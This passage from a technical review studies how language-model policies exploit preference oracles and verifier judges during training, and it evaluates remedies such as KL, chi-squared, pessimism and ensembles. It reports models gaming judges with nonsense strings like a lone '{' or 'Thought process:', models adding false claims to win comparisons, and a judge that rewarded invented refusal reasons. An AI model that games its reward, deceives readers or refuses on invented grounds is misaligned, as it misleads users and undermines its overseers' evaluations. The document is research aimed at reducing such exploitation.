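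The leader turned out to be a reasonable policy in its own right. Over 500 prompts, the gold judge preferred its answers to those of a policy trained with Nash-MD in 54.89% of comparisons. The Nash policy had trained against one of the five preference models, while the leader had only learned to avoid disagreement. The experiment does not include the model that both started from, so it cannot show whether avoiding disputed answers works better than winning comparisons. The leader may have barely changed while the Nash policy got worse. The gap is also only about two standard errors, and the two policies trained for different numbers of steps with different limits on answer length.

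### Predicting the first exploit

Another approach is to audit the judge for known weaknesses before training and predict which one the policy will find. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies judges that check a mathematical answer against a reference solution and accept or reject it, rather than comparing two answers. Some accept nonsense, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", or a bare statement that the answer is correct.

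A policy can only learn such a trick if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

exposure = (how often the starting policy produces the pattern) × (how often the judge wrongly accepts it).

The expected number of rewarded exploits per training step is the number of answers per step, times the fraction of answers that contain the exploit, times the rate at which the judge accepts it. For example, one judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%. If a policy produced "{" in 0.3% of its answers and "Thought process:" in 4%, then with 256 answers per step it would receive about 0.5 rewards per step for "{" and 6.2 for "Thought process:". The second exploit should therefore spread first, even though the judge is slightly more likely to accept "{".

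The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rarely produced such patterns on its own, with only 19 in 174,760 sampled answers containing one. Lyu and colleagues therefore added 14 kinds of pattern to its fine-tuning data at different rates before training it against seven judges. This gave 462 cases to predict, 14 patterns in each of 33 runs. The policy exploited a pattern in 14 of these cases, across 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based on the judge's acceptance rate alone were right in 6 of the 12 runs, and those based on the policy's own rate alone were right in 2.

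Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. Doubling it roughly halved the number of steps beforehand. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues added only two patterns, chosen so that using just one of the two rates would predict the wrong pattern. Before training, they recorded which pattern they expected the model to exploit and roughly when, and they were right about both in every run.

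This is strong evidence that a judge's weaknesses matter only in combination with what the policy tends to produce. But the method covers only patterns that someone has already listed, and the policy produced them often enough only because of the added data. The method also predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it.

A version for pairwise judges would need a different second factor, such as how far a pattern's win rate exceeds one half. The finding that exploitation occurred only on hard problems may not carry over to pairwise training. On hard problems, an accepted trick was often among the few rewarded answers in its group, so it had a large effect on the update. On easy problems, correct answers earned the same reward as the trick. In pairwise training, the average win rate within a group is one half on every prompt,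 so an exploit that beats correct answers would have an above-average win rate on easy prompts too.

### What human comparison settles

Asking people should resolve any remaining doubt about whether a judge's preferences match theirs. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked people after training models on a simulated audience's choices. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. Each model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 different characters. El and Zou fine-tuned the models on the versions that most characters chose. In the variant shown below, the models also learned to predict the characters' comments. The training signal is a pairwise preference, although the method is one round of imitation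 rather than a search for an equilibrium.

GPT-4o then checked each text for several kinds of problem. The table gives the share of texts with each problem and the model's win rate against its untrained version, as judged by the simulated audience.

| Problem | Model | Before | After | Relative change | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% | 50.5% |
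| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% | 55.9% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% | 53.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% | 54.9% |
| Disinformation in social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% | 57.5% |
| Disinformation in social media | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% | 52.4% |

The relative changes make some small effects look large. Each rate comes from 1,024 texts, so Llama's 14.0% increase in misrepresentation amounts to about three more sales pitches. Repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches varied by more than that, from 1.76% to 2.54%. Qwen's increase in social media disinformation, about 32 more posts, is much more convincing. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task even though Llama won more often, so winning did not require false claims. The disinformation check was also narrow,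 covering only whether a text contained numbers that were absent from the source. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography, misrepresentation again rose on average, but election disinformation hardly changed.

In the human test, 38 people compared the trained and untrained Llama models' sales pitches for 49 products. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, which is almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9%. El and Zou's significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the reported p-value of 0.00016 makes the result look more certain than it is. Even so, the simulated audience seems to have predicted people's preferences well.

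The higher win rate was therefore real by the usual test, but the participants saw only the two pitches, without a product description to check them against. In one of El and Zou's examples, a trained model states that a watch case is made of soft, flexible silicone, although the description doesn't mention silicone. A shopper who wants a comfortable case has reason to prefer that pitch and can't tell that the claim is unsupported. People's approval therefore did not rule out false claims. The test also doesn't show that false claims won people over, because too few of Llama's pitches contained misrepresentation to explain most of the 56.2%.

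The incentive is plainer in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), where agents bid for contracts and a client chooses between them using only their public claims. In the version that allowed deception, a Qwen model reviewed an earlier round and rewrote its own instructions. Its win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and its bids contained more false claims. The client was GPT-4o, but a person with the same information could not have checked the claims either.

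An oracle can correctly predict which answer readers prefer and still reward deception, because a false claim that readers cannot check wins as many comparisons as a true one. In that case, making the oracle better at predicting what uninformed readers choose would not help. Raters who can look up the facts would catch some of these false claims, and El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabrications for this reason.

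## What reduces the exploitation of a preference oracle?

No known remedy makes it safe to optimize a policy against a preference oracle without limit. Pessimism, which means assuming the worst about comparisons the data don't settle, has the best experimental support. New labels on the current policy's answers should work against the exploits that policy is using, if the labellers can recognize them. Penalties for moving away from the reference policy have produced better policies, though perhaps not by preventing exploitation. Nearly all of these remedies also work with scalar rewards.

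### Forward and reverse KL penalties

In RSPO, Tang and colleagues added a term to SPPO's loss that penalizes moving away from the reference policy. They kept the rest of the method the same, which let them compare several ways of measuring the distance. The usual measure is reverse KL, which Munos and colleagues also use in their preference game. It averages log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained policy's answers, so it is large when the policy often gives answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Forward KL averages log(π_ref(y)/π(y)) over the reference policy's answers, so it is large when the policy has stopped giving answers that the reference policy gives.

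Reverse KL and forward KL react very differently to a rare exploit. Suppose training raises an exploit's share of answers from one in 10,000 to one half. The reverse KL is then 3.9 and the forward KL is 0.69. If the exploit had started at one in a billion, the reverse KL would be 9.7, but the forward KL would still be 0.69, because it reflects only that the policy now gives its old answers half as often. In theory, reverse KL should therefore give better protection.

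The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds of training with PairRM as the oracle.

| Base model | Penalty | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None (SPPO) | 28.53 | 2,163 |
| Mistral-7B | Forward and reverse KL | 35.44 | 2,286 |
| Llama-3-8B | None (SPPO) | 38.77 | 2,066 |
| Llama-3-8B | Reverse KL | 43.66 | 2,504 |
| Llama-3-8B | Forward and reverse KL | 41.84 | 2,465 |
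| Llama-3-8B | Forward KL | 36.64 | 1,948 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None (SPPO) | 50.54 | 2,471 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Reverse KL | 51.83 | 2,443 |

Reverse KL accounts for most of the improvement. Used alone, it reached 34.21% on Mistral. Forward KL alone shortened the Llama model's answers but lowered its win rate by about two points.

Reverse KL's benefit probably did not come from curbing exploitation. The Llama model's answers were 21% longer with the penalty than without it. On Mistral, a heavier penalty made the answers even longer, although the reference model's answers average only 1,676 characters. PairRM, the training oracle, also preferred the answers of the best penalized Mistral policy to SPPO's 57% of the time on a separate set of prompts. If SPPO had been exploiting PairRM by the third round and the penalty had stopped this, PairRM should have preferred SPPO's answers.

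The penalty may simply have improved training. Reverse KL made the policy's answers to the same prompt more varied, and varied answers give the oracle real differences in quality to judge. This explanation would be more convincing if the answers had also become shorter.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Tang and colleagues compared penalty weights on AlpacaEval 2.0, the same benchmark they used to report the gain, so the best score is probably somewhat inflated. Lowering the forward KL weight from 0.1 to 0.01 in the Mistral mixture reduced the win rate from 35.4% to 32.2%. ArmoRM, a reward model not used in training, scored the penalized policy 0.719 overall and SPPO 0.716.

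Their longer runs are better evidence on overoptimization. SPPO's performance declined after the third round, and a reverse KL penalty reduced the decline. This suggests that the penalty slows overoptimization, as a KL penalty can with a scalar reward. It may not be enough in either case, since Liu, Yu and colleagues found that KL penalties did not prevent overoptimization in policies trained on a judge's scores.

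### Policies that move far without exploiting the oracle

A KL penalty discourages departures from the reference policy equally, whether the policy has learned to pad its answers or to get its facts right. Gupta and colleagues report a possible example, but their paper is inconsistent about the result. They write that on summarization, REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference policy than their own methods, P3O and PRPO, even though REINFORCE inflated the length of its summaries and the other two did not. According to the caption of the plot they cite, P3O and PRPO had the lower KL on both tasks. The example is weak evidence until someone resolves this contradiction.

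REINFORCE did best on summarization with a KL penalty weight of 0.1. P3O and PRPO used a weight of 0.00001, which is close to no penalty, so an explicit KL penalty was not what kept their summaries short.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) supports the same point for scalar rewards. Without a KL penalty, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model was vulnerable to reward hacking. Training without the penalty on a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic produced a good policy at a large KL distance from the reference policy. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent hacking under the ordinary reward model would have ruled out that policy.

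### Chi-squared penalties

Another option is to penalize the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than reverse KL when the policy favors answers that are rare under the reference policy. It is the average of ½(π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² over the reference policy's answers. When the exploit grows from one answer in 10,000 to half of all answers, the chi-squared divergence is about 1,250, while the reverse KL is 3.9.

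*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that this is the right scale because it tracks how unreliable the oracle has become. Let e(y) be a scalar reward model's error on answer y. The average error on the trained policy's answers is the average of (π(y)/π_ref(y))·e(y) over the reference policy's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most

√(1 + 2χ²) × (root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers),

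where χ² is the divergence between the two policies. Suppose the reward model is right about everything except the exploit, which it overrates by 1. Its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers is only 0.01. For the policy that gives the exploit half the time, the bound is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, which is exactly that policy's average error.

The paper combines this penalty with KL. If rewards range from 0 to R, the combined penalty lets training multiply an answer's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, whereas KL alone allows a factor of about e^(R/β). Adding the penalty has just as large an effect in a preference game. The table shows the exploit's share at equilibrium in the earlier game, where the oracle always prefers the exploit to an ordinary answer and the reference policy gives the exploit once in 10,000 answers. The last column uses both penalties, each with weight β.

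| β | KL alone | KL and chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.045% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.088% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.99% | 0.47% |

The penalty would hold the rare answer to the same small share even if that answer were excellent rather than an exploit. The policy can therefore improve only by shifting probability among answers it already gives fairly often.

The theory extends to general preferences, but with a weaker guarantee. For a scalar reward, the paper's method, χPO, needs data that cover one good policy. Its self-play version, used for general preferences, also needs data on strong rival policies.

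The chi-squared penalty has helped less in practice than the theory might suggest. When Tang and colleagues added it to SPPO on Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 28.53% to 29.97%. They had to clip the penalty's gradients to keep training stable, which may have weakened it on the rarest answers, where it differs most from KL.

*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that DPO, IPO and χPO can all fail when a poor answer with few comparisons looks good by chance, because staying close to the initial model is not a strong enough safeguard. This is consistent with the guarantee for χPO, which assumes that the reference policy generated the answers in the preference data. If other models generated them, an answer that the reference policy often gives may rarely appear in the data, and a penalty for diverging from the reference policy does not discourage that answer.

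### Assuming the worst about unseen answers

Pessimism deals with missing data directly. Instead of trusting one oracle, it considers every preference function that fits the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and trains the policy for the worst of them. In the preference game, that means finding the policy

arg max over π of min over π' and P of P(π ≻ π'),

where P ranges over the plausible preference functions.

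Gupta and colleagues show that this natural definition fails with just three answers. The data establish that y₁ always beats y₂. The third answer, y₃, never appears, so its win probability against the others could be anything from 0 to 1. There is no KL penalty. Let π₁ and π₃ be the shares of y₁ and y₃ in the policy.

- If the opponent always gives y₃, the worst case is that y₃ beats both other answers. The policy then wins only in half of the cases where it gives y₃ itself, so its win rate is π₃/2.
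- If the opponent always gives y₁, the worst case is that y₁ always beats y₃. The policy's win rate is then π₁/2.

The policy's guaranteed win rate can't exceed the smaller of these two numbers. The best choice is therefore π₁ = π₃ = 1/2, which guarantees 1/4. A method meant to avoid unfamiliar answers then gives, half of the time, an answer nobody has evaluated. If people would always choose y₁ over y₃, a policy that always gave y₁ would beat this one 75% of the time.

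The problem grows with the number of unseen answers, and a language model can write far more answers than any dataset contains. With 99 unseen answers, by the same reasoning, each gets the same share as y₁, so 99% of the policy's answers would be absent from the data.

Ordinary reward maximization doesn't have this problem, because in the worst case y₃ has a low reward and the policy avoids it. In the game, the worst case always goes against the policy, so y₃ can be bad when the policy gives it and good when the opponent does. The problem comes from having an opponent rather than from the pairwise oracle. If the win probabilities came from a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward of y₃ was unknown, the opponent could use y₃ in the same way, and the pessimistic policy would again split evenly between y₁ and y₃.

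Gupta and colleagues fix the definition by restricting the opponent to answers that the data cover well. The opponent can then give only y₁ or y₂, and the policy does best by always giving y₁. The policy may still give y₃, but gains nothing by doing so, because in the worst case y₃ loses.

They prove that the resulting policy's true win rate against any well-covered rival is at least

1/2 − 2√(Cε).

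Here ε limits how much the plausible preference functions disagree, on average, about pairs like those in the data, and C limits how far a rival may differ from the data. C = 100 covers every rival that makes no answer more than ten times as likely as it is in the data. To guarantee a win rate of 45% against all of them, ε must be about 0.000006, so the guarantee is useful only with a great deal of data. It also doesn't cover rivals that use answers absent from the data. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to avoid exploits, because nobody knows how good those answers are.

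### How P3O puts pessimism into practice

Searching through all plausible preference functions is infeasible for a language model, so P3O trains the policy and the preference model against each other. Each step changes the policy slightly to raise its win rate, then changes the preference model slightly to lower that win rate. A penalty keeps the preference model close to its original predictions on pairs like those in the data. If the policy starts to win with an unfamiliar trick, the preference model can lower the win rate of responses that use it, as long as the data don't contradict that change.

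As in Nash-EMA, the opponent is a moving average of the policy's earlier versions, but the developer can also blend it with the policy that produced the data, which is meant to approximate the restriction on the opponent. But the language-model experiments gave the data-producing policy zero weight, which was the best of five settings on summarization. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the reference policy already being similar to the data. The experiments therefore provide evidence for the adversarial preference model but hardly any for the restricted opponent.

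In tests on small games with three answers, where a computer could search a fine grid of policies and preference functions, the restriction helped most when the rarely sampled answer was bad. When that answer was good, methods without pessimism sometimes did better, because even a few comparisons were enough to reveal its quality. Pessimistic methods in general can miss good but unfamiliar answers.

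On the language tasks, the best evidence that P3O and PRPO exploited the oracle less than REINFORCE did comes from summarization, where REINFORCE scored higher on the training signal but lower when Gemini was the judge. P3O and PRPO won by even more when Gupta and colleagues compared policies from the end of training instead of each method's best checkpoint.

Pessimism can't correct an error that the data support. If raters preferred longer answers, every plausible preference function will favor them too. P3O, for example, stopped the policy's summaries from growing longer than the ones people had preferred, but it kept the preference for length in the data. On helpfulness, its answers still grew longer than those in the data.

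P3O also has to update the preference model throughout training, so it needs more memory and can't use a commercial judge that the developer can only query. The developer must also choose how freely the preference model may change, and Gupta and colleagues tried seven values of this setting on summarization. None of this depends on pairwise preferences, since PRPO does the same with a scalar reward model.

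Forms of pessimism that need less compute estimate how unfamiliar an answer is and lower its score accordingly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n sampling, using random network distillation. One network learns to predict the output of another on familiar inputs, and its prediction error indicates how unfamiliar a new input is. The paper proves that this improves on ordinary best-of-n sampling, but only in a deliberately simplified model that it does not present as realistic.

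### Risk aversion towards the opponent's answers

An answer can have a high average win rate and still do very badly against a few rivals. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. One such measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of cases. Another is entropic risk, which uses the whole distribution but weights losses exponentially.

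Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of beating each of the opponent's answers, while answer B always beats 70% of them and always loses to the rest. B has the higher average win rate, but over the worst quarter of the opponent's answers, A still wins 60% of the time and B never wins, so a player who cares about CVaR prefers A.

Risk aversion makes the policy avoid variation among the opponent's answers, which is different from accounting for doubt about the oracle. An exploit that beats every answer has no bad cases, so it still earns the highest possible payoff. Risk aversion can discourage an exploit only if the opponent sometimes gives an answer that the oracle prefers to the exploit. The ordinary game already limits such an exploit, and risk aversion limits it further.

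Horwitz and colleagues tested the idea on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. A policy won a comparison if an LLM judge preferred its answer and a separate model rated it safer. The table shows win rates on the worst eighth of the prompts for the strongest risk-averse policy, which used entropic risk, and for its ordinary counterpart.

| Prompts | Ordinary (%) | Risk-averse (%) |
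|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.1 | 37.1 |
| Helpfulness and safety labels conflict | 33.8 | 40.3 |
| Low-severity harm | 50.8 | 53.6 |
| High-severity harm | 57.2 | 60.9 |

The direction is consistent, but each row is based on 100 samples, so the worst eighth contains only about a dozen. The paper reports spreads of 5 to 12 points for these figures. The table also shows the best of five risk-averse versions, which beats the ordinary policy by 5.0 points on average on the worst quarter of the prompts. The other four beat it by 0.2 to 2.0 points.

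These results are weak evidence about reward hacking, because a policy can do consistently well by using an exploit that works on every prompt. Horwitz and colleagues treat a sharp drop in performance on harder prompts, against new opponents or under a different preference model as a sign of reward hacking. But such an exploit is compatible with the smaller drops on hard prompts in the table, and with their finding that risk-averse policies vary less from one answer to the next.

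The method adds a problem, because a small sample gives a biased estimate of the tail. If a training step draws eight opponent answers, the worst quarter contains only two. Horwitz and colleagues derive a correction that requires no further samples. Risk aversion about opponents has no direct equivalent for a scalar reward, which involves no opponent. However, a developer can apply the same measures to prompts or groups of users with either kind of oracle.

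### Several oracles instead of one

The other approach is to improve the oracle, for example by using an ensemble. An ensemble combines several reward or preference models and rates an answer highly only if most or all of them do. Gupta and colleagues cite experiments by Eisenstein and others in which ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

However many oracles the developer adds, training can still shift the policy from exploiting one oracle's errors to exploiting errors they all share. Panels of judges have the same problem.

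Pairwise oracles are in one respect easier to combine than scalar reward models, because their probabilities are directly comparable, whereas scalar rewards have no common zero and a developer has to align them first. But pairwise oracles are harder to combine cautiously, because a rule such as taking the lowest estimate breaks the symmetry of the game. If two models give y a 70% and a 40% chance of beating y', the lowest estimate is 40% for y and 30% for y', which don't add up to 100%. Averaging preserves the symmetry but is less cautious.

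Using a larger oracle is a simpler alternative, but it may help less than expected. Tang and colleagues found that, on Llama-3-8B, the KL penalty with PairRM did about as well as SPPO with an 8-billion-parameter preference model, roughly 20 times PairRM's size. These are benchmark results after a few rounds, so the larger model could still take longer to exploit.

### Training the oracle to ignore a feature

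When developers know which feature an oracle overvalues, they can change the oracle's training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. RRM added training pairs for this purpose, which raised a pairwise model's accuracy by 3.5 points.

The amount of data this takes depends on the new pairs. If the longer answer wins in 80% of the original pairs, adding an equal number of pairs in which length makes no difference lowers the figure only to 65%. Reaching 55% takes five times as many new pairs as original ones. Far fewer are needed if the shorter answer usually wins in the new pairs, but such pairs can teach the model to penalize useful detail.

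Developers can also train an LLM judge to resist particular biases. However, the judges trained to give the same verdict regardless of answer order became consistently wrong on some pairs, and MiniMax's attempts to remove length bias in advance often failed.

Debiasing an oracle against one feature, even if it succeeds completely, removes only the exploits that depend on that feature. Suppose a judge gives undeserved weight to length, confident wording and lists. Once the judge stops rewarding length, the other two account for a larger share of its preferences between a policy's answers, and training will favor them more. The policy may still be better overall, especially if length was the most harmful of the three. Debiasing applies equally to scalar reward models, and both lack evidence that it makes exploitation harder, because an improvement on a benchmark of answer pairs doesn't establish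 this.

### New labels on the current policy's answers

Self-play already queries the oracle about new answers, but this is different from collecting new labels to retrain it. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), for example, each round samples pairs of answers from the current policy and uses the oracle to choose the better one. These queries don't update the oracle, so if it wrongly prefers an exploit, its new verdicts repeat the mistake. To correct it, people or a more reliable judge have to label some of the new pairs, and the developer has to retrain the oracle on them.

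Labels are far more informative after an exploit has begun to spread. If one answer in 10,000 contains the exploit, a random sample of 10,000 pairs will include about two that show it. Once a tenth of the policy's answers contain it, a sample of 1,000 pairs will include about 190. The developer doesn't need to know in advance what to look for, because the policy's answers already expose the weakness.

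*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* cites evidence that this kind of feedback reduces overoptimization with scalar rewards, but notes that it is costly and often impractical. The policy may find another exploit after each correction, and the oracle then needs another round of labels. With a pairwise oracle, the new labels should include comparisons between answers that contain the exploit and honest answers, because comparing two answers that both contain it doesn't show whether it should be preferred.

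The labellers also have to recognize the exploit. A stronger judge model costs less than human labellers, but in the experiment with reasoning judges, the gold judge favoured answers that invented requirements and reasons for refusing. Retraining on its judgments would have strengthened the oracle's preference for those answers.
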